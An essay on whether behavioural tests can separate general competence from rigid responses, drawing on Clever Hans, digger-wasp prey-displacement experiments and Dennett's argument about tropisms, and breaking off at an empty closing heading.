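# Whether behavioural tests can show that a competence is general and not rigid

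## What a general competence is and how behaviour might show it

A behavioural test assesses a system, which may be an animal, a person or a machine, only by how it responds to chosen inputs. School examinations are behavioural tests, and so are the puzzles that psychologists set for apes and the question sets that engineers use to score language models (programs trained on large bodies of text to continue it). People usually want such a test to show whether the system has a general competence, which is an ability to respond appropriately across a wide range of situations, including ones it has not met and was not specially prepared for. The system may instead have a rigid repertoire, which is a set of fixed responses, each triggered by a particular stimulus, that fails when the situation changes in a way the set does not cover. Either one can produce a perfect score, so researchers who study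 animal behaviour have long had to ask how far a finite number of observations can tell them apart.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a former mathematics teacher named von Osten showed visitors a horse called Hans in a Berlin courtyard, free of charge. He had taught Hans for four years much as one would a child, using wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, with bread and carrots as rewards. Hans answered mostly by tapping the right forefoot. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) gives examples. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, Hans tapped 9 and then 10, for 9/10. Asked for the factors of 28, Hans tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. The horse apparently knew the calendar, told the time from a watch, spelled German words by tapping the row and place of each letter on the chart, picked out the note that spoiled a chord, and fetched a cloth of any colour the questioner named.

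Many people suspected a trick. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched closely and found no deliberate signals and no unintended signals of a familiar kind. Strangers could also get right answers while von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. Other sceptics thought that Hans had memorised the answers, but von Osten could reasonably reply that the horse solved problems it had never practised. Stumpf counted only 45 ordered pairs of whole numbers whose sum is 10 or less, few enough for a patient man to drill, but with larger numbers and more terms there are soon too many combinations for anyone to teach. Von Osten took the horse's success on new problems as proof that it understood numbers.

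That autumn Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, tried a different test, in which the questioner did not know the answer. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Pfungst then repeated the problem with the total known. He alternated the two kinds of trial throughout, so that a tired or distracted horse would do badly at both.

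| Task | Questioner did not know the answer | Questioner knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% right in 49 trials | 98% right in 42 trials |
| Finding a written word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across all the tapping tasks, Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% of the time when he didn't. Hans did get four of fourteen calendar dates right with a questioner who didn't know the answers, but his keeper was standing by and knew on which days those four fell.

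Von Osten and his supporters explained this too, saying that Hans could sense when a questioner did not know the solution, lost respect for him, and played the fool. The excuse relies on a sound distinction between competence, which is the underlying ability, and performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion and may fall short for unrelated reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on language models that act as well as converse, gives the example of a child who fails a reasoning test because she has misunderstood the wording of the question. A single success or failure therefore cannot settle whether an ability is present. But the excuse fits every row of the table, so more trials of the same kind could never have ruled it out.

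What did dislodge it was a test in which the questioner knew the answer perfectly well and the horse could not see him. Pfungst fitted Hans with blinders fifteen centimetres square and stood to one side, within hearing. Of 35 answers given with the questioner certainly out of sight, two were right. Once he stepped into view, 89% of 56 answers were right. (The size of the blinders mattered. With an earlier, smaller pair, nobody could say in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had managed to peek, and the horse got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted the doubtful trials as unseen would have concluded that Hans did not need to see at all.)

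So Pfungst watched the questioners. After putting a problem, a questioner would bend forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans would begin to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head would jerk slightly upward, and Hans would stop. None of the questioners knew they were doing this. In the laboratory, Pfungst then took the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people concentrated on a number and stopping when he thought he saw a signal. All but two of them made the same movements, mostly of less than a millimetre.

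Pfungst then made the horse give whatever answer he chose. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent forward until he had counted 20 taps, and got 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, held still until 14, and got 14. If Hans had been withholding his arithmetic out of disrespect, he would have had no reason to give these particular wrong answers to a man who knew the right ones.

### Why the variety of questions did not help

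A cue is a feature of the test situation that can produce the right response without the competence being tested. The questioner's head-jerk was a cue for every problem that Hans answered by tapping, whether it concerned fractions, dates, spelling or chords. In other tasks, he nodded when the questioner's head went up and walked towards a cloth when the questioner's body faced it. All these cues were unwitting movements by someone who already had the answer in mind.

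This is why the wide range of questions, which impressed everybody, was such weak evidence. Von Osten was right that each new subject made it less likely that Hans had memorised a list. But the questioner bent forward and jerked his head in the same way for a new sum as for an old one, so the stimulus stayed the same when the problem changed. A transfer test keeps the underlying problem and changes the stimuli, so that responses tied to the old stimuli no longer work. Pfungst's trials with questioners who didn't know the answer were transfer tests in this sense, and a few dozen of them provided better evidence than years of exhibitions.

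People can also deliberately make an animal appear to have a competence it lacks. *Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina's philosophical study of how scientists judge animal minds, describes chickens that played noughts and crosses against customers in American amusement arcades from the 1970s. The birds hardly ever lost, and one beat the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Each bird had learned to peck a switch when a light flashed, and a computer chose the move. Testing the birds against more opponents, however varied their play, would therefore have revealed nothing about the birds' own ability at the game.

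Von Osten could have discovered his mistake by asking Hans harder questions. Pfungst remarks that von Osten never tried the horse on the logarithm of 1000, or on anything else he had not yet taught. If he had, he would have found that no question was too hard for Hans, which ought to have worried him. Hans's mistakes were also informative. He found 1 one of the hardest numbers to tap, but had little trouble with 2 and 3. This order of difficulty is strange for an animal that can count, but understandable for one waiting for a movement that a person must make almost at once. Von Osten had noticed the trouble with 1 and thought little of it.

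### Three claims that a test might support

Much of the confusion about Hans came from failing to distinguish claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the system succeeded on these items. Hans did tap 9 and then 10, and nothing Pfungst found contradicts that.

A stronger claim is that the system would succeed on other items from a stated range. Here everything depends on how one states the range. "Sums" is false. "Sums put by a person who knows the answer and whom Hans can see" is true, and it needs a further condition about distance, because Pfungst found that accuracy held up to about three and a half metres, then dropped sharply, and was gone beyond four and a half. No list of questions and answers, however long, would have suggested that the distance between man and horse belonged in the description. Within its proper range, though, the claim was reliable, and anyone who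 merely wanted right answers under those conditions could have had them. (It is hard to see who would, since the conditions require knowing the answer already.)

The most ambitious claim is that the system succeeds because of one particular inner process, such as calculation. A right answer is weak support for this, because several processes can produce it. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate this with a story used to test whether a child or a language model can keep track of what someone else believes. Maxi's chocolate is moved from one cupboard to another while Maxi is out, and the child or model must say where Maxi will look. A language model may answer correctly because it represents Maxi's mistaken belief, because its training text included the story and its answer, or because some superficial feature of the wording makes the correct cupboard a likelier answer. They therefore distinguish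 between behavioural evidence, evidence about what information the system holds internally, and evidence that the system uses that information.

Behaviour alone can nevertheless support some claims about process. When Pfungst removed a source of information, the horse Hans's answers failed. They returned when he restored it and changed to match when he altered it. This is good evidence about which information Hans was using. It does not show how Hans's brain used a glimpse of a moving head to stop his foot, or whether he had any conscious experience, which is a different question from competence.

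### Proof and strong evidence

A logical proof that Hans could calculate would have to show that nothing without that ability could have given his answers. No run of successes shows this, because for any finite list of problems there could be a system that gets every one right and the next one wrong. If the range of problems is small enough to test in full, the trials do prove success on each problem, but they still don't show what process produced the answers.

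Evidence is a matter of degree, and it can be very strong. Suppose that the horse's chance of a right answer had been 29 in 31 whether or not the questioner knew the sum, and that the trials were independent. The probability of three or fewer right answers in the 31 trials without knowledge would then be about 2 in 10³⁰. That is strong enough evidence, without a proof, to reject the hypothesis that the questioner's knowledge made no difference. But it is not evidence against the hypothesis that the horse answered wrongly out of disrespect for questioners who did not know the sum, because that hypothesis predicts the same results.

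Halina generalises this point using contrastivism, a view in the theory of knowledge which holds that evidence justifies a belief only against the alternatives it rules out. Seeing a striped animal at the zoo justifies the belief that it is a zebra rather than a rhinoceros, but not the belief that it is a zebra rather than a perfect simulation of one. Hans's successes with strangers were evidence against fraud by his owner, and his successes with unpractised sums were evidence against a memorised list. The mistake was to treat calculation as the only remaining hypothesis when nobody had yet tested the one that turned out to be true.

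Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. In his report of December 1904, Stumpf argued that if four years of patient teaching could not bring out a trace of conceptual thought in the horse Hans, this supported the old opinion that horses, and animals below them, have none. Pfungst was more cautious, writing that Hans was a single domesticated animal kept in an unnatural way and that one should generalise from him with care. Pfungst's caution is better justified. Hans had been rewarded with carrots for watching people, so he never had much reason to learn arithmetic, and his failure to learn it is poor evidence about what horses could learn with better training.

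### A scale with several dimensions

Halina argues against dividing all creatures and machines into the rigid and the general. The stock example of a rigid creature is the digger wasp, which repeats one routine when an experimenter disturbs it, and human beings are the usual example of a general one. Halina starts from a broad definition of intelligent behaviour as reaching one's goals in a wide range of environments. This takes both success and flexibility, where flexibility means that the system would have acted differently, and suitably, had the situation been different. Many systems meet this definition in part, so generality is better understood as a matter of degree, along more than one dimension.

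One dimension is the range of inputs a system can handle. After wandering hundreds of metres in search of food, a desert ant can run straight back to its nest from wherever it has walked. But if an experimenter moves it, the ant runs the direction and distance that would have been right before the move, and searches for its nest in the wrong place. Another dimension is the range of goals an ability can serve. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, finds thousands of seeds it has hidden for the winter, yet it is no better than its relatives, and sometimes worse, at remembering colours. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could not use its skill to play chess. A third dimension is the ability to learn, since a system that fails at first in a new situation but soon adapts is less rigid than one that keeps failing.

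A system can score high on one of these dimensions and low on another. Hans responded to some forty questioners and to any sum they set, but, as far as Pfungst could tell, only for food. The horse had learned to read the questioners' tiny movements without anyone intending it, while von Osten was trying to teach it arithmetic.

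## The digger wasp and the moved cricket

The digger wasp is known as the model of a rigid creature because of a single experiment. Unlike Hans, who gave a run of right answers, the wasp fails, doing the same apparently useless thing again and again. Many people trying to explain this have concluded that everything else the wasp does must be equally mechanical.

Digger wasps are solitary, and each female digs her own burrow and stocks it with paralysed insects for her young to eat. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published his observations of the yellow-winged Sphex, a species that hunts crickets. The female stings a cricket several times, paralysing it without killing it, so the meat stays fresh and the cricket cannot shake off the larva. She drags it by the antennae to the entrance of her burrow and leaves it there. She goes down alone, comes up after a moment, and pulls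 the cricket in. Once she has stored three or four crickets and laid an egg on one of them, she closes the burrow with sand and gravel and starts another.

While a wasp was underground, Fabre moved her cricket a few inches from the entrance. She came up, found it, dragged it back to the entrance, and went down alone again. Fabre did this forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. This is a rough transfer test, because the task is still to get the cricket underground but the usual sequence of actions no longer achieves it.

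### How the story spread

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back through the books that repeat it. In 1931 H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells retold Fabre's experiment in *The Science of Life*, a popular work on biology, and compared the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels, each starting the next. In the same paragraph they reported that two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, had repeated the experiment on an American Sphex, and that after several removals she dragged her prey straight into the burrow.

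The next person to retell the story was Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who had co-founded an aerospace company before he turned to science writing. His book *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) includes the forty repetitions and lists *The Science of Life* among its general references, so he very probably took the story from that book. He left out the Peckhams and Fabre's name, and he wrote of "the wasp Sphex" as though all of the more than 130 species in the genus behaved the same way. To Wooldridge, the routine looked like a set of subroutines in a computer's permanent memory. His readers worked in fields such as control engineering and knew little about insects. Keijzer points out that without Fabre's name, they could not easily have checked the story.

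The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted Wooldridge's passage in 1973 and wrote about the wasp for the next thirty years, most prominently in *Elbow Room* (1984), where it illustrates the fear that people too may be mechanical and only seem to act freely. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted the passage in his *Scientific American* column in 1982. He coined the word "sphexish", from the name of the genus, for behaviour that looks thoughtful but repeats mechanically when someone disturbs it. Other philosophers then stated the result as a general fact. One wrote in 1990 that Sphex has a single invariable pattern of behaviour, and another wrote in 2003 that an experimenter can trick all Sphex wasps in this way. The story is still used in teaching. NC State University's *Sand Wasps and Fixed Action Patterns* presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour and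 describes the wasp as "highly rigid and stereotypic".

### What happened when people moved the prey

Fabre's own results were mixed. Every wasp he tried in his first colony repeated the routine as persistently as the famous one, and so did the next generation a year later. In a second colony some distance away, a wasp got astride her cricket after two or three removals, took it by the antennae and dragged it directly into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, at a third site, the wasps repeated the routine every time he moved the cricket.

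Fabre supposed that some families of wasps were cleverer than others, since daughters nest where their mothers did. He still called the wasps that broke out of the loop a minority, without explaining how he knew. Of the three colonies he counted for this species, two were stubborn and one was not. Keijzer suggests that the verdict suited Fabre's general view of insects. Fabre rejected evolution and believed that God had given each species its instincts ready-made.

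The Peckhams tested one great golden digger (*Sphex ichneumoneus*), a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day they moved her grasshopper four times, and the next time she dragged it in without first running inside. A day later it again took four removals, and on the last day she ran inside seven times before she stopped doing so. The Peckhams credited her with intelligence, but if she had learned on the first day that she could skip this step, she should have skipped it sooner on the later days. Repeated removals made her drop it, but nothing suggests that she remembered this the next day.

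In the 1930s the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends improved on earlier methods by marking individual wasps. He studied a species of *Ammophila*, a genus of digger wasps that mostly hunt caterpillars. By moving the caterpillar, he could make a wasp repeat her trip into the burrow up to twenty times, after which she stopped going down, turned round quickly above ground and pulled the caterpillar in. Walter Teschner confirmed the figure of twenty for that species in 1959, but never got more than three or four repetitions from the related *Ammophila sabulosa*. He also tested a single wasp from another genus, who repeated the trip fifteen times and then came up so fast that she seized the caterpillar before he could move it.

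Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test. She studied the great golden digger wasp for five years and published her results in 1985. She chose fifteen spots around the burrow, at two, four, six or eight centimetres from the entrance and in four directions. For each of 31 wasps, she moved the prey to these spots in random order, then finally put it where the wasp had left it.

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
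|---|---|
| Went back inside after all fifteen displacements | 12 |
| Pulled the prey in directly from one of the new positions | 10 |
| Gave up looking for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

The twelve that completed the course all pulled the prey in once it lay in its usual place. Brockmann tested fourteen wasps again. Four stayed in the loop, five broke out, and the rest did neither. About a third broke out each time, so this small sample doesn't suggest that wasps get better at the test after going through it once, and neither does the Peckhams' wasp.

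A finite run of failures does not prove that an animal would always fail, and none of these researchers saw a wasp repeat herself endlessly. Fabre stopped after forty trials because he ran out of patience, and Brockmann stopped after fifteen because she had planned fifteen positions. A wasp that repeats the routine fifteen times may still break out of it on the sixteenth, as some of Baerends's wasps presumably did.

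### Why a wasp might go back inside

The repetition looks foolish if the visit is only a check that all is well, because the wasp has just made that check. Teschner noticed that some wasps also use the visit to get into position to pull in their prey. Many females of *Ammophila sabulosa* enter the burrow head first, turn round inside, come out head first and then drag the caterpillar in behind them. To pass the test, such a wasp must not only skip the visit but also learn to turn round at the entrance. Teschner complained that the older reports, including Fabre's, do not make clear whether the wasps were turning round below.

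This cannot be the whole explanation. Other females of the same species back out of the burrow and turn above ground, so they don't need the visit to turn, yet they too repeated it three or four times. The Peckhams' wasp normally turned round inside. When she abandoned the visit, she went in backwards with the grasshopper on two of the days and head first on the other.

Brockmann instead noted that prey can easily jam in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. She thought that repositioning the prey and going in again was "almost certainly an adaptive response" to this danger. She also listed six natural reasons why the prey might be missing when the wasp comes up. Parasites may matter as well. Fabre wondered whether the wasp goes down to drive out an intruder that has arrived in her absence. If so, it may be worth checking the burrow again even after she has left it only for a moment.

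On sandy slopes, caterpillars slide downhill, so the moved-cricket test happens without an experimenter. Teschner watched one wasp, number 91, bring her caterpillar up to a burrow on a steep slope six times and lose it each time as she turned to grasp it. On the seventh attempt she took hold of it by the middle instead of the front end and dragged it up past the opening. She then turned round while braking it with her legs, and got it in. This is a single observation, but the wasp solved the problem with a method she had not used in the six earlier attempts.

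A habit can be useful and still be rigid. If going back inside is the right thing to do whenever the prey has moved, a wasp with a fixed rule to do so would behave, at least for the first several rounds, exactly like a wasp that took account of the risk of a jam. Brockmann's explanation is therefore a reply to the charge that the repetition is stupid, but it is not evidence that the repeating wasps were flexible. That evidence would have to come from wasps that changed what they did, or from other parts of the wasps' lives.

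### Keeping track of several nests

Baerends made his most important discovery about the same species that he could make repeat the loop twenty times. A female raises several young at once and feeds each in stages. She stocks a new burrow with one caterpillar, lays an egg, closes the entrance and goes to work on another nest. After a day or more she comes back without a caterpillar, opens the burrow and looks inside, and later brings one or two more caterpillars. Later still she makes another visit without a caterpillar, then brings a last batch of three or more and seals the burrow for good.

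Baerends and his future wife replaced natural nests with plaster ones that they could open to change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted their later deliveries to what they had found on the inspection visit, and the effect lasted through that day and into the next. As with Hans, the animal's behaviour changed to match the information that the experimenters had altered. This shows that the wasp uses what she finds in the nest, and that she can remember the result of a single visit for many hours, keeping track of several nests separately.

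Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied wild *Ammophila pubescens* on a heath in southern England and published their results in 2025. According to the University of Exeter, where Field works, a mother can remember up to nine nests in bare sand that holds hundreds belonging to other females. Only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. Mothers fed their young in order of age. When a mother found a dead larva, she laid a new egg in that nest and moved that nest to the end of the feeding order.

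The researchers also swapped some of the caterpillars mothers were about to put into new burrows. Mothers who received a larger one waited longer before bringing more food, and started other offspring in the meantime. In the university's announcement, Field says that wasps can remember what they have fed their young. But the paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, gives a simpler explanation for this result, which is that the mothers timed the delay by inspecting the larva again rather than by remembering the first caterpillar. It seems that people can overstate a wasp's flexibility as easily as her rigidity.

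The evidence for memory of place and order is stronger, because mothers fed their young in sequence without first inspecting them all again. They also fed offspring out of order more often when they had more of them or when a death had changed the sequence, as one would expect of an animal with a limited memory.

Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, came closer to Fabre's method. They offered a paralysed caterpillar at the burrow entrance to 277 wasps of this species, at different points in the routine. Twenty-two of the 25 wasps about to inspect a nest refused it, but 21 of the 25 that had just finished inspecting, often less than a minute later, took it. All the wasps that had only begun to dig a burrow refused, whereas 30 of the 33 that had finished digging accepted the caterpillar and laid an egg on it.

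Oi and colleagues conclude that a wasp's acceptance depends on what she learns during the inspection. Their data fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a fixed sequence in which inspecting triggers accepting, whatever the nest contains. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary what the wasp finds inside. Baerends did this with plaster nests some eighty years earlier, so his experiment is better evidence on this point. The new experiment adds a measure of how abruptly the response to the same object can reverse.

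None of this necessarily applies to Fabre's cricket-hunters, which stock a burrow and close it. Researchers have documented repeated feeding of young in only a handful of Ammophila species (Rosenheim et al., 2025). More commonly, the mother brings all the food in one period of foraging, generally before the egg hatches. Some wasps also do seem inflexible about food. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, a 2025 review, describes a non-social wasp whose mothers appeared to give each offspring a fixed quantity without checking how much was already there.

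### How much the repetition shows

The moved-cricket test shows that in one step of one routine, drawing in the prey, some wasps keep repeating an action long after it has stopped being useful. It does not show this for all wasps, or even for all members of one species. It provides no evidence about how a wasp finds her nest, chooses which larva to feed or decides how much food to bring.

Baerends had a theory of why this step should be more rigid than others. He thought that an insect's behaviour is organised in levels, with broad internal states governing narrower ones, and that each state makes only certain actions available. Drawing in the caterpillar is a state near the bottom, so the wasp has few alternatives to try. If he was right, rigidity at this level is weak evidence of rigidity at higher levels. The theory also explains the wasp's eventual escape, because the quick turn above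 ground is one of the few other actions the state allows. But Baerends himself leaned towards the view that wasp behaviour is fixed, and attributed much of its apparent variety to differences in the wasps' circumstances.

Testing whether other steps are rigid requires disturbing them too, and Fabre did. While a wasp of another species was dragging a bush-cricket by its antennae, he cut them off with scissors. She took hold of the stumps, which were about a millimetre long. He cut the stumps level with the head, and she used one of the palps, the small feelers beside the mouth. He then removed all the palps. She tried to grip the head itself, but it was too wide for her jaws. Fabre offered her one of the bush-cricket's legs, then the long egg-laying organ at its tail, but she would take neither. When he came back two hours later, she had gone, leaving the burrow open and the prey beside it.

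The wasp would have seemed resourceful to someone who saw only the first two cuts, and helpless to someone who saw only the last part. She could switch to gripping another part of her prey if it was attached to the front of the head, but apparently she could adapt no further. This was a single wasp, though, tested with a man crouching over her and her prey in pieces. Fabre found this limit, which is the useful result, only because he kept changing the situation in small steps. Moving a cricket forty times just repeats the same change, and after the first few rounds it adds little except a measure of persistence.

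An animal's mistake can even be evidence of an ability. *An ‘instinct for learning’*, a history of research on how insects find their way home, describes an experiment in which Niko Tinbergen, like Fabre, moved something while a wasp was away. He laid a ring of pine cones around her nest and shifted the ring after she had flown off. When she returned, she searched in the wrong place, looking for the nest in relation to the cones. Because Tinbergen had put the cones there himself, she could not have inherited a response to that particular ring. She must have learned where her nest lay in relation to it.

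### Why the story appeals

Keijzer offers two explanations for why the anecdote has survived despite contrary evidence. One is that it suits both sides of an old dispute about the mind. Fabre, who thought the human mind was different in kind from instinct, could use the wasp to show that insects only appear intelligent. Wooldridge and later writers who regard the mind as a mechanism could use it to show that intelligent-looking behaviour requires only machinery, and then extend the point to people. Neither side had much reason to look for wasps that behaved differently.

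His other explanation concerns how people perceive living things. Simple moving shapes can immediately seem alive to viewers, but Barrett and Johnson found in 2003 that this impression disappeared when viewers could start the movement themselves. Similarly, the experimenter in the wasp story takes control of an animal that had seemed to act for itself, and the reader suddenly sees it as a mechanism. Keijzer presents this as a hypothesis, and results from moving shapes on a screen are weak evidence for how people respond to a paragraph in a book.

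Copying probably explains a good deal as well. Most later writers relied on one page of Wooldridge, where the Peckhams' wasp was already missing. But copying cannot explain why the philosophers Newen and Bartels used the wasp in 2007 to illustrate behaviour without cognition, since they knew of the Peckhams' result. They acknowledged in a footnote that the example might not hold, and added that "the general idea is clear enough".

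## Dennett's argument that every finite mechanism is rigid somewhere

In "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973, reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1978), Dennett argued that any behaviour produced by a finite mechanism will misfire under some conditions, however well it works under others. Philosophers illustrate this idea with the wasp, which Dennett took from Wooldridge. Keijzer showed that real wasps behave less uniformly than Wooldridge described, but the idea does not depend on how they behave, because Dennett used the wasp mainly to introduce a thought experiment. If he was right, his conclusion applies to people as much as to wasps, and nobody who tests for a competence without any rigid spots will find one.

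### MacIntyre on reasons and causes

In the essay, Dennett asks whether people can still be responsible for what they do if physiologists can explain all their movements mechanically, without mentioning beliefs, desires or intentions. Holding someone responsible means treating him as acting for reasons, which requires what Dennett calls the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance assumes that a system is rational and predicts that it will do whatever is reasonable, given its information and goals. Chess players take it towards their opponents, including computers. If a mechanical explanation showed that people were not rational, the stance would be inappropriate, and so would holding them responsible.

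The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that the two kinds of explanation do conflict. He defined behaviour as rational if and only if some logically relevant consideration can influence or inhibit it. A man who puts his umbrella away when told that the rain has stopped is rational in this sense. MacIntyre reasoned that if giving the man this information is necessary and sufficient for changing his mind, nothing else can have been sufficient on that occasion, so neither the state of his glands nor any other prior cause determined what he did. In MacIntyre's view, physiologists might explain more and more irrational behaviour, but they could never show that a rational act was causally determined.

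Dennett replies that presenting an argument has physical effects like any other event. It moves air, vibrates eardrums and changes the listener's brain. The words the man heard can therefore be among the causes of his putting the umbrella back in its stand, and different words would have made a different causal chain. Dennett still sees some truth in MacIntyre's view, because a mechanism lacks the unlimited flexibility that people associate with a rational mind. He uses his argument about tropisms to try to say exactly what a mechanism lacks.

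### Improving the wasp one subroutine at a time

A tropism, in the ordinary sense, is behaviour under the direct control of a stimulus, as when a shoot bends towards the light. Dennett approaches the subject through a chess program, which does not respond at all to a position from draughts. This is not a defect in a machine built for one purpose. He says designers can in principle guarantee that a machine will respond well, relative to stated ends, to a limited number of inputs, as long as the significance of each input is fixed or varies only in a limited number of ways. But they cannot guarantee this under all environmental conditions. Dennett thought the full argument was too long for the essay and referred readers to his book *Content and Consciousness* (1969). He used the wasp to illustrate the claim, not to prove it.

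Suppose that engineers take over the design of the wasp. They think of a condition that defeats her routine, and add a subroutine that detects it and gets round it. To deal with Fabre's trick, for example, they might make her skip the visit underground if she has made one in the last minute. But a parasitic fly could slip into the burrow during that minute, and then skipping the visit would be the mistake. So they make her sniff for flies at the entrance, and now the lingering smell of a fly that has already left is enough to keep her going back down. (Dennett does not specify any repairs, and these are only illustrations.)

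However long the engineers continue, Dennett thinks there will always be another set of conditions that exposes the rigid working of the mechanism. Long before they stop, the wasp will be so perceptive that nobody would call her behaviour tropistic, but the system controlling it will be the same kind as before, only more complicated. Dennett concludes that any behaviour controlled by a finite mechanism must be tropistic in this extended sense.

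The thought experiment rests on a view about meaning that Dennett calls, in an *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), the foundation of everything he has done since 1969. A brain can respond only to the physical form of its input, but the right response depends on what the input means, and the same form can mean different things. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, which usually mean fire but sometimes mean toast. Dennett calls a device that responds to form a syntactic engine, and an ideal device that responds to meaning itself a semantic engine. He thinks semantic engines are physically impossible, but that evolution can produce syntactic engines that very reliably do the right thing. The horse Hans was reliable in this way until Pfungst deliberately delayed the signal.

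### Why Dennett concludes only that people are imperfectly rational

Dennett rejects two inferences that someone might draw from the argument. One is that people are not rational, because they are finite mechanisms. The other takes it as obvious that people are rational and concludes that they must have an infinite, non-mechanical mind that physiology cannot explain.

People who believe the mind is not a mechanism often cite Einstein and Shakespeare. Dennett answers that for every stroke of genius there are a thousand lapses, and that only perfection would support their argument. More examples of genius would not help, because a finite mechanism could in principle produce any finite number of them.

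The other inference relies on a feeling that whatever is mechanical is "merely" mechanical. Dennett thinks this feeling comes from examples with very short explanations, such as the knee-jerk reflex. If a physiologist described the control system of one man's behaviour in twenty volumes of fine print, the word "merely" would lose its force. Strander, in *Tropism and Equivocation*, notes that Dennett developed this point in *Elbow Room*. There he treats the wasp story as an "intuition pump", a thought experiment that produces a particular intuition by emphasising some features of a case, and criticises it for leaving out complexity.

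A response can have a mechanical cause and still be a good one. A working desk calculator has to display 108 when someone multiplies 18 by 6, and 108 is still correct. Dennett concludes from the argument only that nobody could design a person to respond rationally in every contingency, and he thinks this should alarm no one. Chess players already rely on this limit when they predict that an opponent will forget about a knight once the queen has moved.

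### Strander's reconstruction

Strander sets out the argument that Dennett attributes to MacIntyre in numbered steps, which amount to the following:

1. Any system that has a mechanistic explanation is tropistic.
2. There are logically relevant considerations that do not affect a tropistic system.
3. If there are relevant considerations that do not affect a system, it is not rational.
4. If a system is not rational, the intentional stance does not apply to it.
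5. So the intentional stance does not apply to anything that has a mechanistic explanation.

Dennett accepts the first two steps and, as Strander reads him, denies the third, because he thinks rationality comes in degrees. Strander agrees with this reply but doubts that MacIntyre made the argument. MacIntyre's definition requires that *some* relevant consideration can affect the behaviour. The obvious meaning of "some" is "at least one", but the third step works only if it means "every". If the obvious reading is correct, MacIntyre's idea of rationality is close to Dennett's, and Dennett has refuted a claim that his opponent did not make. Strander adds that MacIntyre never mentions tropisms and reasons from a definition of rationality, whereas Dennett presents him as starting from mechanism.

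Strander then accuses MacIntyre of a different mistake, equivocating on the word "determine". In his example, a good roll of two dice is defined as one that scores more than seven. Only the score then determines whether a roll is good, but it would be absurd to infer that chance did not determine how the dice fell. Similarly, MacIntyre's definition makes responsiveness to reasons the only thing that determines whether an act counts as rational, but this leaves open what caused the act. Strander recommends that Dennett use this reply instead.

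Strander is probably right about MacIntyre, since Dennett's version does need the less natural reading of "some". But this does not affect the argument about tropisms, because its first two steps do not use MacIntyre's definition. Neither reading of "some" is useful as a standard for a test. The weak reading would count Baerends's wasps as rational, because they responded to at least one relevant consideration when they brought more or less food depending on what they had found in the nest, while the strong reading would exclude everybody.

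### A finite program that is never wrong

The argument goes wrong in the step from "finite" to "fails under some condition". The method of addition that children learn at school is finite and never fails. They write one number above the other and work through the columns from right to left. In each column they add the two digits and the carry from the previous column, write down the last digit of the result, and carry 1 if the result is 10 or more. The largest possible result is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1, and a table with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries covers every possible column.

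A short proof shows that the method works for numbers of any length. Let A and B be the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two numbers, S the number formed by the k digits of the answer written so far, and c the current carry. Then

A + B = S + c × 10ᵏ

at every stage. The equation holds at the start, when k and all the other quantities are 0. If it holds after one column, the table ensures that it holds after the next. So it still holds when the columns run out, and writing down the last carry completes the correct sum. Nobody arrived at this method by thinking up one awkward sum after another and adding a subroutine for each.

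Dennett might object that every real adding machine has limited memory and so fails on numbers that are too long for it. That is true, but the limit is on the machine's performance, not its competence. With more memory, the same 200 entries would handle the longer numbers. More memory would not help a wasp that has no rule for moved crickets, because it lacks the competence to deal with them.

The argument does not apply to addition, because the right answer depends only on the form of the numerals and a finite set of rules determines it in every case. Dennett partly allows for this by making an exception for inputs with a fixed significance, but he limits the exception to a finite number of inputs, and addition shows that this limit is unnecessary. His conclusion therefore needs the further premise that the standards of appropriate behaviour are open-ended, so that no finite set of rules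 can determine the right response in every situation. An adding machine used to make out restaurant bills is subject to such standards. If a waiter drops a dish, the machine will still add its price correctly, even though the customer should not be charged for it.

The premise is plausible for a wasp's life, and more so for a person's, but Dennett's thought experiment does not prove it. The engineers make their repairs one at a time, and even if that process never ends, a more general design might cover all the cases at once, as the table does for sums. The evidence for the premise is people's long experience of writing rules, as in law, and then meeting cases that the rules handle badly.

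A system that learns complicates the argument, since it can in effect write its own subroutines. Dennett can reply that its learning mechanism is also finite, and that some conditions will mislead it. But even if there is always some condition that would defeat the system, the same condition need not defeat it every time, since the system might learn to overcome each failure in turn. To find out, a tester must repeat a failed item after giving the system a chance to learn from it.

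### What a tester can conclude

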